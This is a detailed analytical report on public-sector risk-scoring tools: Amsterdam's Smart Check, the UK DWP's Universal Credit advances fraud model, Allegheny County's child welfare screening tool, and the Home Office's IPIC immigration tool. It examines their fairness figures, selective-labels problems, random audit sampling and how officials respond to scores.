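### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a model that would avoid unequal selection from the start. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun described the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), an investigation for MIT Technology Review with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The model, called Smart Check, scored welfare applications and was meant to take over from caseworkers in choosing which ones to send for investigation.

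Smart Check used fifteen characteristics, including earlier benefit applications, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid details such as postcodes that could stand in for them. They also chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from the characteristics, so a person can see which of them raised a score. With such a model, the Dutch official could have seen the reasons for a flag.

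The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and then tested it for bias. Although the model did not use nationality, it wrongly flagged people with a non-Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. To correct this, the developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less. In the next tests, the two groups were about equally likely to be wrongly flagged.

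In 2023 the city ran a live pilot on about 1,600 applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch citizens and women now more likely to be wrongly flagged. Smart Check also flagged more applications than caseworkers did and was no better at identifying those that needed investigation, although the city had hoped for fewer and better-targeted investigations. The city abandoned the project that November, after spending roughly half a million euros.

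The pilot covered 1,600 applications. Once the city had divided these by nationality or gender and kept only the flagged ones, some groups must have been small enough for chance to affect the bias results. More seriously, the training data came from people whom someone had already chosen to investigate, so balancing the errors in that data did not guarantee balanced errors among new applicants. The system did no better than caseworkers, and that was reason enough to stop, whatever caused the bias to reverse.

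Amsterdam's comparison was also more demanding than one with random checks, because a model can easily outperform random selection and still do no better than the staff it would replace.

### Advances on Universal Credit

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants usually wait about five weeks for their first payment and can ask for a repayable advance if they cannot manage until then. In 2024–25 DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each. Auditors estimated that there were 100,000 fraudulent requests in the first eighteen months of online applications, worth between £98 million and £147 million (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

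Since 2021, DWP has used a machine-learning model to estimate the probability that a request for a Universal Credit advance is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or refuses them. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, put the number of people scored at about a million a year. In its transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published in December 2025, DWP withholds the number of requests the model handles and most details of its data, on the grounds that fraudsters could use them.

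According to the record, the referral contains no risk rating, and DWP does not tell the employee that the model sent it. Some of the referrals are control cases, which the model did not pick out as high risk. This protects against automation bias and confirmation bias. The Home Office showed its visa officials the colour rating, and the Dutch tax administration told its officials that a case was suspicious without telling them why, whereas a DWP employee has to judge the request on the evidence.

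A flag can still delay payment, even when the request is approved. According to DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), people whose requests were not flagged typically received the money the same day. When the model flagged a request and an employee then approved it, the median delay was one day. At least half of these applicants therefore waited a day or more for money they needed urgently. The median does not show how long the slowest cases took. DWP points out that its other fraud controls cause the same median delay, and that it used to require every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. Compared with that requirement, the model is much less trouble for most applicants.

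DWP used to put flagged Universal Credit claims on hold while officials investigated, according to *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. Neil Couling, a senior official, told MPs that the department had stopped doing this routinely after feedback from claimants and elected representatives.

### "Always a human"

For most applicants, approval of the advance is automatic, and a person decides only if the model or another control has raised a concern. This follows from the department's fairness assessment, which compares the delays for flagged requests with those for requests "that are approved automatically". The department calls human review "the ultimate safeguard", and the same assessment says that a person always makes the decision and the model never does, but this is true only of the flagged requests.

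The safeguard therefore protects people from refusal by software but does not affect who has to undergo a review. DWP says that claimants can appeal against payment decisions in the usual way, but someone who is flagged and receives their advance late has still had a favourable decision, so they have little to appeal against. They may not know that a model was involved. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that people need this information to exercise their rights.

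Official descriptions can make flags hard to count. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. *Social Security Benefits* (UK Parliament, 2026) records the reply, which gave none of these figures and said that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That may be correct if a check before an advance is paid does not count as a fraud investigation, but a model has still selected the person waiting for the check.

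It is also unclear whether the results justify the checks. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), a letter to MPs, Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, said the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years. Employees had refused about 7,000 requests it flagged. DWP estimates that fraud and error in advances fell from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25, but these ranges overlap, and the department also introduced other controls. It did not tell Trendall whether the savings had exceeded the model's cost. Selman said such limited gains raise doubts about whether the tool is proportionate.

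### Whom the UK model flags

The fairness assessment, published in July 2025, covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares groups using two ratios. The first shows how often the model flagged a group's requests, relative to a comparison group. The second shows how often employees refused the requests the model had flagged. DWP treats a flag as correct if an employee then refused the request.

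| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
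| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure for people aged 66 and over is based on only 0.1% of the requests, because few people of that age can claim Universal Credit. The figures for people aged 55 to 65 matter more. The model flagged them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and its flags were correct little more than half as often.

DWP does not publish the underlying rates, so this example uses invented ones to show how the ratios affect people with valid claims. Suppose that for every 10,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, the model flags 200 and employees refuse 40 of those. For every 10,000 requests from people aged 55 to 65, it would then flag 560, and employees would refuse 65 of those. The other flagged requests would succeed after a delay, 160 in the younger group and 495 in the older. Whatever the true rates are, the older group's risk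 of such a delay is at least 2.8 times as high, because its requests are flagged 2.8 times as often and a larger share of those flags are wrong.

The result for nationality is more open to argument. A flag on a non-UK national was about as likely to be correct as a flag on a UK national, but non-UK nationals with sound requests were more than twice as likely to face a delay. People who define fairness as equally accurate flags may accept this, but not those who think everyone with a sound request should face the same risk of delay. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* described both non-UK nationals and claimants aged 45 and over as over-referred, and noted that they were more likely to have to find extra evidence.

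DWP's test is weaker than either of these standards. A result passes if the two ratios move in the same direction. Couples pass, since both their ratios are below 1, but a flag on a couple was only a quarter as likely to be correct as a flag on a single claimant. With the same invented rates for single claimants, the model would flag 166 requests from couples, of which employees would refuse 8 and approve 158. Among single claimants, it would flag 200, of which they would refuse 40 and approve 160. Couples would therefore face almost as many needless delays as single claimants, with only a fifth as many refusals.

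DWP concluded that there was "minimal" concern about discrimination, but promised to retrain the model because of the results for age and nationality. Those results may no longer apply to the current model. DWP has since sent MPs a letter, dated 10 July 2026, about a separate assessment of the model's effectiveness.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its own inquiry in August 2026. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) reports that the department had satisfied the IMA, partly with classified information, that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. This is compatible with the ratio of 2.27 because, as Amsterdam discovered, a model can flag foreign nationals more often without using nationality if the details it does use are more common among them. The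 IMA also decided that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage. The published figures neither confirm nor refute this, because they group all non-UK nationals together.

Other forms of discrimination are even harder to assess. Age was the only legally protected characteristic in the analysis. DWP relies on optional questions for most of the others, and fewer than 70% of the people flagged gave usable answers. Amnesty International told MPs, in evidence quoted by Trendall, that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". An earlier internal analysis obtained by the Public Law Project found disparities related to age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

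### Checking claims that nobody flagged

All these figures on correct flags cover only requests that someone examined, a limitation known as the selective labels problem. In the example with 10,000 claims, an office that checked only the 1,000 flagged ones would find 150 wrong claims but would not learn how many of the other 9,000 were wrong. Its records would be the same whether that number was 150, as the example assumes, or 600. With 600, however, the model would catch a fifth of the wrong claims instead of half, and would be only twice as good as random checks.

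Training a new model on these records does not help, because the model would learn to recognise the kinds of wrong claim that the old one already flagged. A new type of fraud could continue for years while the claims involved are recorded as honest.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged claims. If the office checks 900 of the 9,000, it should find about 15 wrong ones, which suggests that the model missed about 150 in total. This estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval that would run from about 80 to 220, but it is precise enough to rule out 600. The office can also compare groups this way, but it would need a much larger sample to do so with any confidence.

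Learning this takes 900 extra checks, which nearly double the office's work, and 885 of them fall on sound claims. A sample of 300 would find only about five wrong claims and give a range of roughly 20 to 280. Without extra staff, the office would have to skip the checks on 300 flagged claims to make time for that sample. At the average success rate, it would miss 45 wrong claims it would otherwise have caught and find five in the sample, though it would miss fewer if it skipped the flagged claims with the lowest scores. The office could also pay the sampled claims before checking them, so that the sample delayed nobody's money, but it would then have to recover any wrong payments.

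The random checks must be as thorough as the others. If officials know which files come from the sample, they may skim them and miss fraud. DWP avoids this by mixing a random sample of low-risk advances with the other referrals and not telling officials which is which. It reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective as its random sample at identifying fraudulent requests.

The fairness assessment says the sample combines low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means that DWP took the same fraction of each group, which would make the sample representative of all requests. It can't mean that half the sample came from each group, because the high-risk half alone would then give the sample at least half the model's success rate, and the model could never appear more than twice as good.

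On that reading, there is a simple relation between the 2.9 and the fraud that the model catches:

share of fraud caught = advantage over random checks × share of requests flagged

In the invented example, the advantage is 5 and the office flags 10% of claims, so the model catches 50% of the wrong ones. With an advantage of 2.9, DWP's model would catch about 6% of fraudulent requests if it flagged 2% of requests, and 29% if it flagged 10%. It would have to flag more than 17% to catch half. DWP withholds the share of requests it flags, so outsiders cannot tell how much fraud the model misses. The department's random sample should provide much of the information needed to estimate this, but Schofield told MPs that there is no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests.

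DWP does have such a programme for most of its spending on benefits. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the department examines random samples of claims for five or six benefits each year. In 2025–26, it sampled benefits that made up 91% of its spending. Overpayments of Universal Credit were an estimated 8.5% of spending, down from 9.7% the year before. The samples also reveal underpayments caused by officials' mistakes, which came to about £1.2 billion across all benefits. A model that looks only for fraud is not designed to flag these underpaid claimants.

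Random samples do not settle whether an office should score people for fraud at all. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, law enforcement and migration. It argues that nobody can reliably measure a person's risk of committing fraud, and that models target marginalised groups even when the data are otherwise flawless. A random sample corrects for bias in who gets checked, but officials must still judge whether an error was fraud. If they are quicker to suspect dishonesty in some groups, the sample will reproduce that bias. It is more useful for finding out whether a payment was wrong, which is often easier to establish than the claimant's intent.

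DWP is now testing a model on people who already receive Universal Credit. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the model would help choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, a large programme of checks on existing claims, and that staff would make all the decisions. With little extra work, DWP could run the model on the claims in the annual sample, whose errors officials have to establish anyway, and count how many of the incorrect claims it would not have selected.

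## Child welfare calls: a risk score shown to the official

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, officials see a computer's risk score on screen when they decide whether to investigate a report of possible child neglect. The score comes from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model the county introduced in August 2016. For most reports the tool is a decision support system, since officials read the score together with the caller's account and the family's records. DWP, by contrast, does not tell its employees that a model has picked out a request.

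The officials also sort cases, because they decide which families an investigator visits. Software did the sorting in the visa and benefit offices, but here a person does it with advice from software. For the highest and lowest scores, the software also makes a provisional choice.

### From the call to the decision

The county must investigate every report of what state law defines as abuse, including physical and sexual abuse. It can choose whether to investigate the rest, which make up about four-fifths of all reports and mostly concern problems such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) puts the workload at more than 80 decisions a day.

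An official known as a call screener writes down the allegation, lists the people in the household and looks them up in a county database of earlier child welfare reports, court cases, time in jail and contact with other public services. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the next steps, based partly on visits to the office and interviews with thirteen staff. The screener recommends whether to investigate and only then runs the tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20. A supervisor reads the report, including the score, and makes the final decision. This order gives the screener some protection against automation bias, but the supervisor sees the score before deciding.

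If the supervisor chooses an investigation, a different official visits the home. That investigator never sees the score, so the score can affect whether a visit takes place but should not influence the investigator's conclusions.

The county wanted the tool because screeners could not read and make sense of all the available records in time. The county says that before 2016, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and closed a quarter of the highest-risk ones without an investigation. "Risk" here presumably means the model's score, in which case these figures show how often the screeners' decisions differed from the scores, but not which were right.

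### What the score predicts

The developers trained the first version on nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014, using about 800 details from county records. It combined two models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. The tool converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and showed the screener the highest score for any child in the household. If one child scored 6 and 9 on the two models and her brother scored 16 and 11, the screener saw 16.

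The county later dropped the model that predicted repeat reports, because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. For example, a hostile neighbour who keeps phoning makes another report likely even if the child is safe. The score now estimates only the risk that a court will order the child removed from home.

A score of 20 is the highest possible, but it doesn't mean that removal is likely. With a similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado, children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years, and children who scored 20 had a 35% chance (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*).

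Removal is also an imperfect measure of harm. It depends on what officials discover and what a judge decides, so the model learns from past decisions, including mistaken ones. Selective labels are a problem here too, because abuse that nobody discovers does not lead to a removal.

Several screeners told Cheng and colleagues that the tool gave high scores to families with long records of public services and low scores to families who could pay for private therapy. The county has replied that for 45% of families, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families got without benefits. Both claims can be true, because poor families may also have more of the other records that raise a score, such as public mental health treatment.

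Another complaint was that the tool did not properly account for the allegation. One screener said the score would be the same even if the caller reported that a father had killed the mother in front of the children. This gap is serious in a system that decides alone, but much less serious in decision support, because the screener has just heard the allegation. The score summarises the family's history, which the screener may not have time to read.

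### A default for the highest scores

The first version labelled a report a "mandatory screen-in" if any child's foster care score was 18 or more, but a supervisor could still decline to investigate after documenting the reasons. The label covered 29% of the children in reports where the county could choose whether to investigate.

The rules have changed several times since. In April 2024, the county said that if the score was 18 to 20 and the household had a child under 16, the screen showed a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of a number, and the case software selected an investigation by default. If the score was 12 or less and every child was at least seven, the screen showed a "low-risk protocol" notice and the software defaulted to no investigation. Supervisors could change either default, and the county said they regularly did.

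At these two ends of the scale, the tool works more like triage. A family with a score of 15 is investigated only if an official chooses to, while a family with a score of 18 is investigated unless a supervisor prevents it. This differs from the quick stream in a visa office because a supervisor looks at every report and can undo the default before it affects the family. But accepting a high-risk default takes less effort than overriding it, as it did for red visa applications in Croydon. The county's review of the research cites interviews by Anna Kawakami and colleagues in which some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing.

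The tool is still in use, according to the department's undated web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The county has also planned to give screeners feedback on when their overrides improve or worsen decisions.

### When the score was wrong

For more than a year after the launch, a technical fault fed the tool wrong information. Some database queries returned zero even when a family had a history, so some scores were too low or too high, though most were right or nearly right. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to study how officials responded to wrong scores, which nobody could ethically have shown them on purpose in real child welfare cases. The study recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores officials had seen.

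The researchers first checked whether officials were using the tool. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, probably because staffing limited how many it could investigate. But after the launch it investigated more of the highest-scoring reports and fewer of those with low and moderate scores. It investigated 71% of the reports that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%.

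The officials did not follow the faulty scores blindly. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. These choices appear to have been good. Investigators opened a case for services in more than half of the investigations where the displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in the same range.

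Officials were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that showed the mandatory label and 57% of those that showed it by mistake. The difference suggests that they noticed some of the errors. But some of the mislabelled families may have had true scores of 16 or 17, so many of these investigations could still have been justified. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that officials corrected for overstated risk.

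Officials investigated families who qualified for the mandatory label at about the same rate even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. If they could recognise these families without the correct score, it is unclear why launching the tool raised the rate from 58% to 71%. Perhaps the new routine made officials read the records more carefully, or there were too few badly wrong scores to reveal a difference.

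The fault was also unusually easy to catch, because screeners could still read the correct records in the database and had learned to make these decisions before there was a score. Errors caused by biased training data are much harder to spot, because nothing in the family's file contradicts the score.

### Racial disparities with and without the officials

Cheng and colleagues asked whether officials' decisions were more or less equal across groups than decisions based on the score alone. They compared the actual decisions with those of a hypothetical system that investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and no others. The table shows the share of children in each group whose families the county investigated, or would have investigated under that system, in cases where it had a choice.

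| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials before the tool, 2015–2016 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Officials with the score, 2016–2018 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| The score alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

The racial gap was less than half as large with officials as it would have been with the score alone. This difference depends partly on the cut-off, since a score of 15 produces the second-largest gap of any cut-off from 10 to 20. The officials' gap was smaller than the score's at every cut-off in that range.

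The interviews suggest how this happened. In one case the researchers observed, a family had a score of 20, but the child was already in custody, so the screener saw no point in an investigation. In another, the score was only 11, but the screener recommended an investigation because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, earlier truancy and neglected teeth. Some screeners also took into account that callers were quicker to report Black families. One supervisor said that narrowing the gap was "not the intention".

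A county deciding whether to introduce a score needs a different comparison, between officials who have it and officials who don't. On these figures, the gap shrank by only 2.3 points, from 11.3 to 9, and something other than the tool may have changed in the meantime. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that a system without officials is purely theoretical, because the county never meant to use the tool that way. They instead compared decisions before and after the tool's launch in almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019.

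Before the launch, officials were about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The researchers estimated a gap of 8.8 to 10.5 points even among children with the same potential for future maltreatment, so differences in risk could justify only a small part of it. After the launch, the overall gap fell by 3.3 points. The gap in removals from home within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or roughly half.

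Most of the change was among high-scoring reports, which are usually the ones with a default. The default may therefore have done more to make decisions consistent than the information in the score did. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan belonged to the team that built the tool, but their method is open to inspection and their result is in the same direction as Cheng's.

In a before-and-after study, other changes can be mistaken for the effect of a tool. The reports that the county must always investigate provide a check, because the score plays no part in that decision. *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), the county's summary of an evaluation by two Stanford researchers, reports that the share of discretionary investigations that led to an open case fell by 20% after the launch. The share for mandatory investigations fell by 18.4%, so most of the decline probably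 had nothing to do with the tool. The county also reports that the racial gap in removals disappeared, but its table does not mark that result as statistically significant.

### Trials with and without the score

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems, because chance determines which cases come with a score. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial with 4,681 cases in a county that Allegheny's review identifies as Larimer County, Colorado. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed the latest reports and chose which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted removal to foster care. There was no default, and teams did not have to look at the score, but they did so in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

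Grimon and Mills measured the results using hospital records. This was a good choice because the child welfare agency's own records depend on its decisions. If officials investigate more families, they will probably discover more abuse and remove more children, even if children are no safer. Hospital admissions for injuries depend much less on which families the agency investigates.

Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups. The score seems to have helped the teams choose better which families to investigate. They investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health. Serious injuries are uncommon, so the estimate probably rests on a fairly small number of children and may be imprecise.

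Surprisingly, teams with the score did not investigate more high-scoring children than teams without it. Their written notes suggest that the score shifted their discussions towards family structure and how a family's circumstances had changed since earlier reports. The improvement was greatest in complicated cases. A team that doesn't have to piece together a family's history has more time to consider the new allegation. The score predicts removal but not whether a visit would help, and the team may also realise that another investigation would add little for a high-risk family the agency already knows well.

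Differences in harm between racial, ethnic and income groups halved, but the reductions were not statistically significant. Only 4% of the children were Black, so the findings about them are especially uncertain. The teams shown the score investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, with no detectable increase in harm.

Grimon and Mills also estimated that officials who saw the score did better than the score alone would have. They calculated this rather than testing it in an experiment, because legal and practical obstacles prevented them from letting the software decide.

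*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes another trial, in which decisions followed a different pattern. The trial randomised 4,752 reports over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors use the score to decide which cases need closer scrutiny. With the score, officials placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services, while little changed for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and racial disparities did not appear to grow. The fall is encouraging, but reports are harder to interpret than hospital admissions because a child in foster care may be reported less often simply by being away from home.

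Eiermann and colleagues studied how officials in Douglas County talked about the score by analysing transcripts of meetings about 207 reports. Some of the teams had access to the score as part of a trial. Officials paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. When a score contradicted their own view, they tended to explain it away, often by saying that the model relied too much on old records. The researchers identified only two decisions that officials changed because of a high score. The meetings took place soon after the tool was introduced, and staff might rely on it more once they were used to it. The score could also have influenced decisions that look unchanged in the transcripts, by leading teams to discuss different facts.

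### What override rates leave out

Public bodies often cite overrides as evidence that officials use their own judgment. In Allegheny County, published override rates for the mandatory label include 34% of reports in De-Arteaga's data, 21% of children in Cheng's, and about a quarter of decisions in an earlier study that the county cites. The studies cover different periods and count different things. Even an accurate override rate would not show whether the score improved decisions.

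Suppose three offices each receive 200 high-scoring reports and show officials the score for a random half of them. In each half, 40 of the 100 children are in danger. Officials in all three offices override 30% of the high scores they see, so each office investigates 70 of those 100 families.

| Office | Investigated without the score | In danger among these | Investigated with the score | In danger among these |
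|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| B | 45 | 20 | 70 | 36 |
| C | 60 | 35 | 70 | 30 |

In office A, the score changes nothing. In office B, officials reach 16 more children in danger but also carry out 25 more investigations. In office C, they carry out more investigations but reach fewer children in danger, perhaps because they read the files less carefully once they have a score. The override rate is the same in all three offices, and the difference shows only in the comparison with unscored cases.

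The Allegheny figures also show that officials' agreement with a tool can overstate its influence. After the launch, officials investigated 71% of the reports that deserved the mandatory label, but they had investigated 58% of such reports before the tool existed, so it can account for at most a modest part of that agreement. In Larimer County, someone who looked only at how often teams investigated high-scoring families would have made the opposite mistake and concluded that the score was useless.

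This kind of trial suits decision support because an office can withhold the score without changing anything else, including the staff, time and records. In a triage system, the score also determines those things. Hiding the colour from a visa official would not give a green application more time, so a trial would also have to change the application's stream.

An office that can't run a trial may still be able to use its records to compare cases with and without a risk score. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large US county where a technical limitation left some child welfare cases without a score. Such a comparison is informative if the unscored cases are otherwise similar to the rest.

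### Selective adherence and other kinds of work

Child welfare staff discuss difficult cases with colleagues and know that a mistake could lead to a child's death. Officials elsewhere may work alone and under less scrutiny, so they may treat advice differently. One danger is *selective adherence*, which means following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. Participants read a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told it came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. People were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the experiments.

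The researchers interpreted this as a lack of evidence for automation bias, but their test was narrower than the usual meaning of the term. People who trust an algorithm and an expert equally may still trust both too much. The result therefore suggests that officials do not give a computer's advice more weight than an expert's, but it does not show whether they give that advice the right weight.

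The second experiment, with 904 members of the public, also varied the ethnic background of the person in the case. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, to about the same degree whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment repeated this with 1,345 civil servants and found no such pattern. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the public in other ways, and people may be more careful in a survey than at work.

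Evidence from real decisions is mixed. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that officials' willingness to follow high scores made racial disparities worse. They contrast this with Alex Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This contributed to a wider racial gap in detention.

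An overall override rate can hide this difference. If officials follow 80 out of 100 high scores for one group and 50 out of 100 for another, the combined override rate is 35%. An office would have to compare the groups at the same score and, ideally, compare decisions for each group with and without the score. Without the second comparison, it might blame the score for a difference that officials had always made.

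Broader reviews do not establish how common these problems are. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) examined 35 systematic reviews of AI in government for *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for the UK public sector. They were surprised to find little about automation bias, but found some evidence of selective adherence. They also found that officials sometimes use a tool they distrust or ignore one they trust, so surveying staff about trust is a poor substitute for observing their decisions. Their possible remedies include designs that force officials to pay attention, although officials may dislike using them.

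The guide also recommends a strict division of labour, in which people may not interfere with tasks that software clearly does better. This is reasonable for calculating a total from complete records, but it suits child welfare poorly. The score may predict removal better than the official can, but the official knows what the caller has just said and whether a visit could help.

Larger comparisons suggest that the average effect of such tools may be small. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, studied 121 counties in eight US states and found that adopting a predictive tool reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by around 1%. The decline was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Hispanic and Black children. This figure alone doesn't show whether there was less abuse, fewer mistaken findings or more missed cases.

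Results from one office can also become outdated as its staff change. The screeners who coped well with the faulty scores had years of practice without a tool. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions were closer to the score than those of senior colleagues who had worked without it. This could mean that newcomers use the score well or that they have not learned to question it. An office could find out which by withholding the score from a random share of cases and comparing how the two groups decide them.

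## UK immigration: recommendations and AI-written summaries

An official given a risk score must still work out what to do about it. One UK Home Office tool instead recommends a specific step against a person, such as preparing to remove them from the country, and an official accepts or rejects the recommendation. Two others write summaries for the officials who decide asylum claims, covering what an applicant said at interview or what the department has published about the applicant's country. All three are decision support systems, though the recommendation tool also sorts cases.

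### Accept, reject or hold

Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), first piloted in 2016, is a Home Office tool that covers people whom the department may be able to detain or remove. It checks the department's records against "business rules", which are sets of conditions that include or exclude a case, and lists the people who match. It does not use machine learning. Depending on the rule, it recommends a step such as preparing someone's removal, detaining them when they next report to the Home Office, or passing their details to another public body.

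Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a campaign group's complaint to the UK's data protection regulator, analyses the redacted training guides that the Home Office released under freedom of information law. In the guide for removals, an official works through a list of recommended people. Each person's page has tabs for personal details, documents, reporting, barriers to removal, harm, family and vulnerability. The guide tells the official to also consult the main case records, held in separate systems, before deciding "whether IPIC has appropriately recommended the individual".

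The official then accepts the recommendation, rejects it or puts it on hold. A hold needs a reason, such as referral to a manager, and lasts until the official accepts or rejects the recommendation. The table compares accepting and rejecting.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | None required | One from a menu, sometimes with an optional note |
| Work in other systems | Enter the action, or it will not happen | Record the outcome, so that IPIC does not recommend the person again |
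| Time to change the choice | 5 days | 20 days |

On the IPIC screen, rejecting a recommendation takes more effort than accepting one, but it may not take more effort overall. The Home Office told the regulator that accepting a recommendation does not start anything by itself, because staff still have to enter the action in the main casework system. This explanation is in the Information Commissioner's Office's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), and at least one of the training guides confirms it. An official who accepts may therefore have more to do that day than one who rejects. But carrying out the action is part of the team's ordinary work, whereas only officials who disagree with IPIC have to give a reason.

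The extra step hardly matters when the reason for rejecting a recommendation is obvious. If the screen shows that someone has an undecided asylum claim, rejecting the recommendation should take seconds. The step matters more when an official has a doubt that is hard to put into words, perhaps because a doctor's letter in the main record suggests an illness that the vulnerability tab doesn't mention. Accepting is then easier, and IPIC will not show that the official hesitated.

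The Home Office asks staff why they reject recommendations so that it can find faults in the rules or the data, which is a good reason to ask. This seems to have worked poorly during the pilot. The department's evaluation found that staff chose "not listed" disproportionately often, and it recommended changing the menu of reasons. The listed reasons may not have fit the cases, or staff may have picked the quickest option. The Home Office could remove the imbalance between accepting and rejecting a recommendation by asking for a reason in both cases. It would learn more by asking staff to name the fact in the main record that supports their choice, because someone who had not opened the record would struggle to answer.

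Privacy International also objects that officials have more time to change a rejection than an acceptance. This seems less important, since busy officials probably rarely return to a finished case.

### Why officials accept more

The same evaluation reported an "increased accepted rate" compared with the previous way of working. Privacy International cites this as a sign that the Home Office knew of the risk of rubber-stamping, but better recommendations would also raise the rate. Suppose IPIC recommends 100 people, of whom 20 are unsuitable, 8 for reasons visible in IPIC and 12 for reasons found only in the main record. Officials who check both will accept 80, while those who check only IPIC will accept 92, including 12 they should have rejected. But careful officials would also accept 92 if better rules left only 8 of the 100 unsuitable.

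The office could find out which had happened by giving a random sample of accepted cases to a second official, who would have the main record but would not know IPIC's recommendation. The annual check that the Home Office described to the ICO instead takes a random sample of data from a feature or business rule. For some cases, assurance staff sample accepted recommendations and can overturn them, but Privacy International found no sign that they have more training or information than the officials they check.

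The rejections that Privacy International knows about mostly concern clear obstacles, such as a missing travel document. One would expect this if officials looked only at IPIC. However, the evidence comes from one law firm's clients, and the published complaint leaves out the details.

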